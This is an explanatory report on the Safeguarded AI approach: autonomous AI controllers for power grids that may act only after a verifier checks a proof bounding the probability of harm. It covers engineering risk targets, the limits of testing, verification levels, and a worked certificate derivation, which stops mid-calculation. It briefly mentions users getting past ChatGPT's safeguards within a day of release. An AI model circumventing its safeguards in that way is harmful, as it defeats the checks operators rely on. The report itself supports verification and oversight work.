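# Autonomous AI in critical infrastructure under quantitative safety guarantees: economic value and the cost of assurance

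## What is being proposed, and what question does it raise?

Safeguarded AI is a proposal to let AI systems run power grids, telecoms networks, supply chains and similar systems without a person approving each decision. Before the AI may act, a computer must check a mathematical argument that the probability of a defined serious harm stays below a stated number. The best-known version comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research, which in 2024 committed £59 million over four years to a programme of the same name under David "davidad" Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) compares the intended assurance to what people already expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

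Most AI reaches its users on weaker evidence than a quantitative safety guarantee. Its developers test it, try to break it and watch how it behaves in use. AI released on this basis is called mainstream AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind the programme, Dalrymple (2024) reports a common view that guarantees either will not work, or would take too long and yield too little compared with using frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. ARIA wanted to show that this view is wrong about the economics as well as the mathematics.

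### Critical infrastructure, and who controls it

In this report, critical infrastructure means any system whose failure endangers lives or stops essential services, including electricity, water, transport and telecoms. The European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities defines it as any asset, facility, network or system that an essential service needs to run. The British government's definition, reproduced in *Critical National Infrastructure* by the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), covers infrastructure whose loss would cause major damage to essential services, possibly with many casualties, or damage national security.

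Most of these are also cyber-physical systems, in which software decisions act on physical equipment or operations. *Cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, adds that such a system's behaviour depends on its computational and physical parts together. So a rule about a controller's inputs and outputs can establish that a small change in a sensor reading will not flip a command, but not that nobody gets hurt. That requires a mathematical description of what the command does to the equipment and to the people who depend on it.

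Operators can give AI different degrees of control. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes today's grid control rooms, where people watch thousands of data points and decide how to route power, while automatic systems follow fixed rules, such as sounding an alarm when a temperature passes a threshold. The most limited use of AI is decision support, in which the AI forecasts demand or proposes a schedule and a person decides. An operator might next let the AI act alone within narrow limits, or act unless somebody objects in time. Under autonomous control, the AI's decisions take effect without a person approving each one.

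Simple automatic devices on the grid already react to faults in well under a second, so the usual argument for autonomous AI, that software can react in milliseconds, is incomplete. AI might add the ability to weigh forecasts, prices and the state of thousands of devices at that speed. But a person cannot review decisions made that quickly, so the safety argument has to rest on something other than the dispatcher's judgement.

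### An example: batteries on a regional grid

Mains electricity in Britain alternates 50 times a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) has to keep it within 0.5 Hz of the target and aims for 0.2 Hz in normal conditions, according to NESO's *What is frequency?* Control-room staff do much of this balancing through the Balancing Mechanism, in which NESO accepts "offers" to raise generation or cut demand and "bids" to do the reverse. It does this partly to match total supply to total demand and partly to relieve lines that cannot carry any more power. For sudden faults, NESO buys fast response, including a service called Dynamic Containment that acts within half a second. Reserve is spare capacity that replaces lost supply after the fast response, and some of it is in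 power stations that run at part load so that they can raise output at once. The supplier EDF Energy describes this back-up as sized to a credible worst case. In one of EDF's scenarios, a cable failure suddenly removes 1.4 gigawatts of imports.

Batteries, like other forms of storage, help balance a grid by moving energy from one hour to another (NESO, *How do we balance the grid?*). A regional grid could have a few hundred large batteries and an AI controller that decides every minute which of them charge, which discharge and how much energy each keeps in reserve. If the controller decides well, the batteries store surplus solar power at noon and release it in the evening, and fewer gas plants have to run at part load.

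It can also make bad decisions. It might sell most of the stored energy at six o'clock and have little left when a power station trips at seven. It might set every battery charging in the same minute and overload a line. The whole connected network shares one frequency, so one region's batteries cannot control it alone, but a large fleet that charges when it should discharge, or the reverse, can turn a manageable fault into a serious one. Caution also reduces revenue, because the operator cannot sell energy that evening if it is held back for emergencies. Performance given up to cover cases that rarely or never occur is called conservatism, and a safety guarantee tends to require some of it.

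### What the guarantee claims

A quantitative safety guarantee is a conditional statement. Given a world model M, the probability that a harm H occurs within a time T is at most p:

P(H occurs within T | M) ≤ p

For the battery controller, H might be "the controller's actions push the frequency outside 49.5 to 50.5 Hz", with T set to one year and p to one in 10,000. This value of p is only an illustration, though Dalrymple mentions the same annual figure as a common limit on dangerous failures in nuclear plants. Somebody has to choose every term in the statement.

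Choosing H is harder than it looks. The 2024 thesis gives an example in which harm counts only if it would not have happened had the AI done nothing. Under this definition, the controller is not responsible for a regional blackout that a storm would have caused with the batteries idle, which seems fair. But suppose the operator has retired some gas-fired reserve because the batteries now replace it. If the controller then fails to respond to a fault, it has done nothing, so it has caused no harm under this definition. The operator would disagree. To count this failure as harm, the baseline would have to be something like "the old reserve was still running".

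M is the world model, the mathematical description of the grid and its surroundings. It need not be a single forecast. In the formal definition that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give, the model assigns to each state of the world and each action a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. The set is there for uncertainty that nobody can honestly put a number on, such as how drivers will charge their electric cars under a tariff that does not exist yet. The bound then has to hold for every distribution in the set, including the least favourable. The rest of their definition consists of the following:

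- a policy, which is the AI's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far;
- a safety specification, which gives each pairing of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1 (here, the probability of H);
- a verifier, an algorithm that computes or bounds that value, ideally by way of a certificate, a proof that is easier to check than to find.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range. ARIA uses the term "gatekeeper" for the world model, specification and checker that together determine whether an AI may act.

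The guarantee depends on the condition "given M", and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues offer a simple way to see how much. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved that the policy meets its specification over n steps. One should then assign a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ to the policy meeting the specification in the real world. At one decision a minute for a year, n is 525,600, and an ε of one in a million lowers that bound to about 59%. The true figure could be much higher, because many modelling errors would do no damage. Still, a very small p does not help much if the model is unreliable, and Dalrymple therefore wants operators to keep checking, for as long as the system runs, that the grid behaves as the model assumes.

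### How this differs from testing

Dalrymple sets the guarantee against the two most common ways of vetting an AI model before release. The rules for passing differ as follows.

| Method | What the assessors examine | When the system passes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A sample of the model's answers to a finite set Q of questions | The estimated share of unsafe answers is at most p% |
| Red-teaming | Outputs that skilled users provoke while trying to cause the worst | They find no unsafe output |
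| Quantitative guarantee | Every starting condition C in an infinite family I | For each C, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p% |

An evaluation gives an average over the questions somebody thought to ask. The guarantee covers each starting condition in the family separately, so good results in many cases cannot offset a terrible result in one. For the battery controller, a starting condition would be a combination of charge levels, demand, wind and solar output, and lines out of service. Most of these vary continuously, so there are infinitely many combinations and no test campaign can cover them all. A proof can cover them all at once, just as a proof about all triangles doesn't require measuring them.

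Past testing gives some support to the worry. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They accept that testing can provide an estimate of how often a system fails. A driverless car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while road conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple adds that fixing a fault found in testing can create another. If tests show a controller wrongly shutting down a power station at peak demand, engineers may forbid shutdowns above a certain demand, and that rule could then block a shutdown needed because of an equipment failure.

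The comparison makes the guarantee look stronger than it is in one respect. Tests exercise the actual system, while the proof concerns a model of it, and the family I contains only conditions that the modellers could describe. Dalrymple's own example of a gap in testing is a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. A proof would cover that case only if the world model included how transformers heat up. The comparison also starts from chatbots, whose users can type anything. Testing a grid controller would involve much more than a list of questions, since the firm selling it would run it through thousands of simulated faults and then try it on a small part of the network. Even so, that evidence would not establish a bound for every condition in the family.

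### The claim ARIA set out to refute

The 2024 thesis divides the programme into three technical areas, each addressing a different objection. The first is that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The second is that, even with such a specification, training an AI to provably satisfy it is unlikely to be economically competitive. The third is that, even if such systems existed, no one would really use them because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead.

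ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the August call for proposals in the applications area, gives a sharper and slightly different version of the objection about demand, that "guaranteed safe AI will provide no additional economic value beyond mainstream AI." A product can have economic value and still find no buyers, for instance because the public gets the benefit while the operator pays.

ARIA planned to answer this question by demonstration. About ten teams would share £5.4 million to study customers' needs, gather data, and write models and specifications by hand. In a second phase, which ARIA dropped before it began, two to four teams would share a little over £8 million more to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. The stretch goal was for an operator to use the technology in real operations by 2028, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.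 Electricity was the standard example. At the launch, ARIA cited the £7 billion cost of balancing Britain's grid over 2022/3, and Dalrymple's 2025 essay gives a figure of over £3 billion a year. Both figures are totals for the whole activity, not estimates of what AI would save.

One of ARIA's selection criteria was "need for high trust", under which it looked for applications where unreliability already keeps AI out. That is a sensible place to look for customers, but a success would have shown value in fields chosen because mainstream AI does poorly there, without showing how many such fields exist.

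### Three questions inside one

"Additional economic value" runs together questions that can have different answers:

1. Does autonomous AI create value compared with the way people run the system now?
2. Does a guarantee unlock value that a regulator, insurer or operator would otherwise refuse?
3. Does the guarantee cost more than it saves?

Some invented numbers for the battery controller show why they need separating. Suppose autonomous control is worth £10 million a year more than present practice. The guarantee costs £2 million a year in modelling, proof and monitoring, and another £1 million is lost to conservatism. That leaves £7 million, ignoring the small risk that remains under the guarantee. The guarantee itself is worth that £7 million minus whatever the best permitted alternative would bring.

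If the regulator refuses autonomous AI without a guarantee, and the only alternative is present practice, the guarantee is worth the full £7 million. If the regulator would accept mainstream AI, the operator could get the £10 million anyway, less the expected damage from accidents, so the guarantee pays only if it prevents more than £3 million of damage a year. The operator could also use mainstream AI as decision support, with a dispatcher approving its schedules. This might capture £8 million of the £10 million, in which case choosing the guarantee instead would lose £1 million a year, even though autonomous AI creates value and the regulator refuses to allow it without proof.

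Some of ARIA's measures of success address these questions better than others. The main aim in the Dalrymple thesis was to beat *existing operations* on performance and robustness. Meeting it would show that AI is useful, but the gain might have nothing to do with the guarantee. The thesis also sets a threshold for safeguarded systems of more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, but this is part of an argument about whether rival developers could agree to hold back while safer methods mature. A grid operator choosing between two controllers would be unlikely to accept so little of the benefit. The most informative comparison, planned for the machine-learning area, was between a controller with verified safety bounds and *non-certified baselines*. It would have measured how much performance the guarantee adds or removes, but only in simulation, which cannot show whether a regulator would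 have rejected the uncertified controller.

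## How safe must the controller be, and could testing show it?

Whether a regulator refuses an uncertified controller would depend on how rare it wants serious failures to be and whether ordinary tests can show that they are that rare. Engineers in other dangerous industries have used numerical limits for decades. These limits differ widely, partly because the engineers count different things.

### The targets engineers already use

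IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It sorts safety functions, the automatic actions that keep equipment out of danger, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges here are from the glossary of the engineering-software firm itemis. The right-hand column shows them multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year.

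| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 114 to 1 in 11 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,140 to 1 in 114 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 11,400 to 1 in 1,140 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 114,000 to 1 in 11,400 |

The battery controller's illustrative limit of one in 10,000 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, at the strict end of SIL 3.

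Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the risk people will tolerate, as the controls manufacturer Omron explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* When a function runs continuously, the hazard occurs as often as the function fails dangerously, so that failure rate must itself be low enough. For a function that acts only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. If the battery fleet needs its backup controller once every two years, and the operator will accept one resulting blackout in 10,000 years, the backup may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed.

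These numbers apply to random hardware failures, as itemis points out. A relay, for example, wears out, and its manufacturer can measure how often. A software mistake, however, is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right circumstances arise. The standard deals with such mistakes mainly through rules about how engineers specify, write and check the software. Most errors of an AI controller would be of this kind, so a SIL can specify how rare dangerous failures should be, but it doesn't provide a way to show that a neural network meets that target.

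Aviation has the strictest well-known target. Under European and American certification guidance for large airliners, any failure condition likely to destroy the aircraft should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. According to the European guidance, this number came from accident history. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million flight hours for all such faults together. The regulators then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the ceiling equally among them, so 10⁻⁹ is the limit for each condition. An operator who applied this target to the battery controller would have to decide whether it covered one cause of a blackout or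 all causes combined.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, set a target for the chance of severe core damage of one in 10,000 a year for an existing reactor and one in 100,000 a year for a future one. The target for existing reactors matches the nuclear figure that Dalrymple uses. But core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone, because the containment building may hold.

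### Tolerable risk, and the price of reducing it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts deaths. The framework in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into three regions. At the top, HSE rules an activity out whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. At the bottom are risks that people regard as trivial in daily life. In between, people tolerate a risk for the sake of jobs, cheaper goods or an electricity supply, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps reducing it as far as is reasonable. HSE gives these boundaries for risks of death:

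- 1 in 1,000 a year is the upper limit for an individual worker;
- 1 in 10,000 a year is the upper limit for a member of the public who bears the risk in the wider interest of society;
- 1 in a million a year is the line below which the risk is broadly acceptable for either;
- 1 in 5,000 a year is the upper limit for an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more.

HSE describes the figures as guidelines and admits that the individual limits "rarely bite". Construction workers, for example, had a risk of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, far below the 1 in 1,000 allowed. HSE still relies on the framework for its own decisions, though it does not offer it as guidance to firms. In a 2025 notice about its inspectors' guidelines, HSE wrote that it had no intention of changing the principles.

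An operator can't simply copy one of these limits for a power grid. The blackout across Spain and Portugal in April 2025 killed at least eight people and did billions of euros of damage, as Dalrymple notes. Eight deaths among some 60 million residents is an individual risk of about 1 in 7.5 million. If such a blackout happened every year, that risk would still be below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, and each blackout would fall well short of HSE's 50-death criterion, but no government would tolerate it. HSE accepts that public concern often matters more than individual risk, and that its 50-death criterion may not suit hazards unlike an industrial plant, such as a burst dam. Much of the harm from a blackout is economic, so a sensible limit for the controller has to count lost supply as well as deaths.

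Meeting a limit is also not always enough, because British law requires firms to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE reproduces in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

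HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses this as a calculation. A firm divides the cost of a precaution by its benefit in money, and may reject the precaution only if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE does not fix the factor, but it is above 1 and rises with the size and frequency of the possible harm. Suppose the battery operator could avoid £1 million a year of expected harm by holding extra reserve at a cost of £3 million a year. The reserve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a disproportion factor of 2 the operator could still refuse it, but with a factor of 5 it would have to pay. The choice of factor thus determines how much money a country wants its operators to spend on each unit of safety.

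This fits awkwardly with a guarantee of the form P(H) ≤ p, because the ALARP test still applies below the bound. A certificate for one in 10,000 would not be enough if a cheap change to the controller could cut the risk to one in 50,000. In practice, regulators often look at whether engineers followed a recognised standard. Ladkin (2008) reports that HSE uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system has reduced risk as far as the law requires. No comparable standard exists yet for a world model and a certificate, so the first operator to present them would have to make the case without one.

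### Who should choose the number?

HSE acknowledges that its boundaries come from deliberation and negotiation, and reflect what the people involved value and what is practicable, rather than scientific findings. The 50-death criterion originated with a cluster of industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE's advisers later endorsed the same level of risk for the transport of hazardous goods, and it became a general criterion.

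A recent review of British nuclear regulation has reopened the question of who should decide what risk is tolerable. An interim report by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent panel led by the economist John Fingleton, found that current interpretations of ALARP encourage risk aversion among firms and regulators, which adds expense and delay. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), concluded that the government, not each regulator, must define a national standard for tolerable risk. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025), the lawyer Lloyd Nail expects this recommendation to matter well beyond the nuclear industry. The government plans to finish all the resulting reforms by the end of 2027, if the parliamentary timetable allows (World Nuclear News, *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*, 2026).

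In ARIA's revised programme thesis of May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann treats the acceptable level of risk as a choice that the people it affects must see as legitimate. ARIA is funding research on how diverse groups can deliberate about safety specifications, and on bargaining methods that combine their preferences when those preferences are only partly known. The stated aim is a specification close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection.

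Combining customers' preferences into one safety limit needs research because the result can depend heavily on the method. Suppose one group would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious blackout each year in return for lower bills, while another, whose relatives depend on medical equipment at home, would accept only 1 in a million. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2,000, which barely reflects the cautious group's preference. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 32,000, a limit sixteen times as strict. Surveying these preferences is also difficult because few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Deliberation, in which participants learn how each limit would affect their bills, might help.

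The operator is badly placed to choose the safety level alone, since it keeps the revenue from running the batteries hard while hospitals and households bear most of the harm from a blackout. But its engineers can estimate how much each further tenfold improvement in safety would cost, and a minister or regulator could then choose publicly from those options. Consulting the public first seems worthwhile, but it probably could not replace an official decision, because somebody has to answer for the choice after an accident.

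### How much a clean record proves

Suppose somebody has chosen the limit. The simplest way to check it would be to run the controller and count failures. Assume that serious failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is

P(no failures in t hours) = e^(−λt)

If λ were high, a clean record would be an unlikely stroke of luck. The usual convention is to reject any λ for which the luck would have had a probability below 5%. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λt = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after t hours without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that

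λ ≤ 3/t

Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years in one control room. The looser limit of one failure in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years. A single failure in that time would lengthen the test.

The calculation also overstates what the test can show, because it assumes that the controller and its surroundings stay the same throughout and that the test conditions are as difficult as real ones. Strictly, the test has to start again after a software update, unless the developer can show that the update changes nothing relevant.

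Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined reliability growth models and redundancy as ways around the limits of testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find and fix bugs, but they also need impossible amounts of testing to demonstrate very low failure rates. With redundancy, two separately written programs that each have a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour would both fail in the same hour with a chance of only 10⁻¹⁰, provided they fail independently. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments cannot establish independence at these levels, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Experiments with several versions of the same program also gave reason to doubt that they fail independently. An AI controller with a backup raises the same worry, because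 an unusual state of the grid may be hard for both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by considering what an observer should believe after a test. An observer who starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give the system roughly even odds of surviving another t hours. After one year without a failure, the observer should therefore put the chance of a failure in the next year at about one in two, far above one in 10,000. To be confident in a very low rate after a feasible test, the observer must have held most of that confidence beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of that confidence, including good engineering practice and experience with similar products, and found that combining such evidence helps but still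 does not justify confidence in so low a rate.

This conclusion is uncomfortable for advocates of proof too, because confidence in the world model needs its own evidence.

### What a large fleet can show

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars on American roads, where human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety through test driving before putting them on sale.

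Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has reached the smaller distance. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel by the end of June 2026. At its reported pace of more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), it would have passed 275 million in July. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
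|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The top row represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence, and chance is not a plausible explanation. It comes from the company itself, but the underlying crash reports are public, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

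The comparison still has gaps. Waymo adjusts for where in a city its cars drive but cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so the data show that Waymo is safer than present traffic, but not that it is safer than a sober, attentive person. The most serious category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not directly answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths.

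Waymo decides whether each version of its software is safe enough before releasing it. It bases that decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. The crash statistics serve as a check afterwards. A developer can work in this order on the roads because each early mistake endangers only a few people, and the fleet can grow as the record improves.

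Even this much driving is far too little to show that a system meets the strictest targets. At 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours. If the cars had had no serious failure in that time, the 3/t rule would support a claim of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. That is in the SIL 2 range, and the aviation target is nearly 300 times stricter. At 4 million miles a week, reaching the 3 billion hours that the aviation target requires would take some 360 years. Fleet data work so well for cars because the cars are compared with human drivers, who crash often enough for a difference to show.

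### Simulation and earlier evidence

A developer can also gather experience in simulation, much faster than real time, but simply repeating simulations is not enough for rare events. To estimate a probability of one in 10,000 a year to within about 10%, the developer would have to simulate a million years of grid operation.

Rare-event sampling reduces the amount of simulation needed by making rare failures more frequent in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a major line and a large power station fail within the same hour once in 1,000 years. The developer simulates this double failure once every ten years, 100 times its real rate, and gives each resulting blackout a weight of 1/100. If 5% of these double failures lead to a blackout despite the battery controller, 10,000 simulated years will contain around 50 blackouts. After weighting, the estimate is one blackout from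 this cause every 20,000 years. Without rare-event sampling, the developer would need to simulate a million years to get as many blackouts.

With this method, if the developer overlooks a dangerous combination, the simulator produces it only at its tiny natural rate, and probably never. The estimate is then too low, even though it looks precise. It also depends entirely on the simulator.

A proof depends on its world model in the same way, which weakens one argument for guarantees. The 340,000-year figure rules out field testing as a way to establish very small probabilities, but it does not rule out simulation. If engineers trust a model enough to prove things about it, they can also run many tests in it and report a probability with a margin of error. A proof also covers the combinations that testers did not think to make more common in the simulation. The value of this extra coverage depends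 on how many dangerous combinations a good team of testers would miss, and there seems to be little evidence on that for grid controllers.

Prior evidence can also shorten real-world trials, at least for detecting faults that cause frequent failures. Suppose the design work justifies a 90% belief that the controller meets its limit of one failure in 10,000 years, and a 10% belief that it contains a fault that would cause a failure every ten years on average. Ten years without a failure would reduce the probability of that fault from 10% to about 4%. If the suspected fault would instead cause a failure once in 1,000 years, the same trial would reduce its probability only to 9.9%, so the trial can help expose a bad controller but is nearly useless for distinguishing an adequate one from an excellent one.

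### Why one national grid benefits less

A national grid lacks most of what makes Waymo's figures persuasive. Waymo's fleet gathers about 160,000 hours of driving a week, while a control room gathers 168 hours of operation. The few hundred batteries in the example do not count as separate trials, because they share one frequency and a single controller commands them all, so a bad decision would affect them together.

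The operator also cannot easily start small, because the most dangerous behaviour appears only at the scale where a failure is already serious. Running ten batteries on an autonomous controller would yield useful evidence about sensors, communications and everyday decisions. It would not show what happens when 300 batteries start charging in the same minute, because ten are too few to disturb the grid.

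Lowering the standard to "no worse than people" helps less than it does on the roads. Suppose that control-room mistakes cause a national blackout once every 50 years. By the 3/t rule, the AI would need 150 years without causing one to show that it does no worse. The human rate would be little better than a guess, since a country has at most a handful of such blackouts. Pooling data across countries shortens the wait, but 100 grids with the same controller would still need 300 years without such a blackout to show a rate of one in 10,000 a year. The grids also differ in layout, generation and weather, so a year without a blackout on one is only partial evidence about another. Each grid changes as its owner adds batteries and closes power stations, so records from ten years ago describe a different network.

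Operators can also study more common events. Frequency drifts out of its normal band, lines run close to their limits and reserves fall short far more often than blackouts occur. If an AI controller halved the number of these near misses, operators could soon measure the improvement, much as Waymo's injury crashes could be analysed statistically years before its most serious ones. But near misses predict blackouts only if both have the same causes. A controller could hold the frequency closer to 50 Hz on ordinary days by using its batteries heavily, which would leave less energy in them if two power stations failed.

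## How can an AI controller be given a numerical guarantee?

Field trials cannot show that a grid controller fails less than once in 10,000 years, so most of the evidence has to come from calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues propose doing that calculation with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They grade the more and less rigorous ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

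| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No numerical result |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
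| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly | Formal logic, with neural networks representing some concepts | Automated attempts to provoke failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
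| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A bound that is never below the true probability in the model |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The columns are separate scales, so level 4 in one does not correspond to level 4 in another. One system can also mix levels. For the battery controller, engineers could write down the physics of the power lines and have experts audit it. Level 5 would suit a rule that doesn't depend on the surroundings, such as that the software never sends a battery a command above its rated power.

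Customers are harder to model. An accurate and readable description of human behaviour may not be possible, so here the world model needs a set of possibilities instead of a single forecast. Suppose the region has 100,000 electric cars with 7-kilowatt chargers. If the model allows for all the owners plugging in at the same minute, the controller must always be ready for an extra 700 megawatts of demand. If the modellers can defend a limit of half the cars, the controller need only be ready for 350 megawatts, which is cheaper but less safe.

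The most important boundary in the verifier column lies between levels 7 and 8. At levels 6 and 7, the estimate would become exact if the computer ran forever, but nobody knows how far off it is when the computer stops. Level 8 adds a bound on that error. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, yet ARIA's programme also accepted level 7. After consulting outside experts, Dalrymple widened the 2024 thesis to include estimates correct only in the limit, provided that developers use adversarial training. A regulator given a figure of one in 10,000 should therefore ask which level produced it.

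For formal proofs, the framework treats level 9 as enough and does not require level 10. People do not have to follow the proof themselves if they trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. An untrusted AI can then do the proof search, which today takes scarce specialist labour, because the checker rejects wrong proofs.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

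ARIA's example of a specification compares the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, and Ammann's revised thesis of 2026 keeps this comparison. One way to make the comparison is to run the world model twice with the same weather, faults and customer behaviour, once with the controller's actions and once without them. A blackout counts against the controller only if it happens in the first run and not in the second.

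Suppose that with the batteries idle, blackouts occur in 20 of 10,000 simulated years. The controller prevents 12 of these blackouts, fails to prevent the other 8 and causes 2 new ones. ARIA's specification counts only the 2 new blackouts, whereas a plain limit on blackouts would count all 10 that occur. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, the controller exceeds it under ARIA's specification, even though it halves the number of blackouts. Some people will think this is right, for the same reason that a doctor who saves many patients still may not kill one, while others will care more about reducing the total number of blackouts.

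The comparison is much more lenient about failures to act, as with the controller that leaves the batteries idle during a fault after the gas-fired reserve has closed. Dalrymple and colleagues offer another definition that deals with this case. It gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1 and sets a default score for what people would normally expect in the circumstances. An action causes harm if two conditions hold:

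- the outcome scores below the default;
- a different action would have led to a better outcome.

In the example, the blackout scores far below the default and discharging the batteries would have prevented it, so leaving them idle counts as harm. With this definition, someone has to choose the default instead of imagining that the old gas plants are still running. A factory that accepts interruptions in return for cheaper power should presumably have a lower default than a hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and expect it to be hard to apply in a complex world model.

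It is often easier to specify a whole system than its parts. Engineers can define a car collision precisely, but they cannot define what it means for a camera system to recognise every object correctly. On the grid, a correct demand forecast would be hard to define exactly, but the frequency limits are two numbers. These limits are also simple enough to show how a proof works.

### One certificate, from start to finish

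A certificate for this kind of problem can be a function B that assigns a danger score to every state of the system. It has to satisfy three conditions for some number c that is zero or more:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the expected value of B one step later is at most c above its present value.

If all three hold, then

P(the system reaches an unsafe state within N steps) ≤ B(start) + cN

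To see why, we can freeze the system the first time it reaches an unsafe state, so that B keeps its value there. The expected value of B rises by at most c per step while the system is running, and B doesn't change once the system is frozen, so after N steps the expected value of B is at most B(start) + cN.

That expected value is an average over all the ways the N steps could go. If the system reaches an unsafe state, B ends at 1 or more; otherwise it ends at 0 or more. So the average is at least the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Since the average is at most B(start) + cN, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is also at most B(start) + cN.

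Now let x be the deviation of the grid's frequency from 50 Hz. Suppose that in each step the controls remove a tenth of the deviation, and random changes in supply and demand add some noise w:

x′ = 0.9x + w

Here x′ is the deviation one step later. The noise averages zero whatever the current deviation, and has a standard deviation of 0.005 Hz. A deviation of 0.5 Hz or more in either direction is unsafe. A natural danger score to try is

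B(x) = x²/0.25

This is never negative, and it reaches 1 exactly at the limit, because 0.5² is 0.25. For the third condition, the expected value of (0.9x + w)² is 0.81x² + 0.005², since the cross term averages zero. Dividing by 0.25 gives

E[B(x′)] = 0.81 · B(x) + 0.0001

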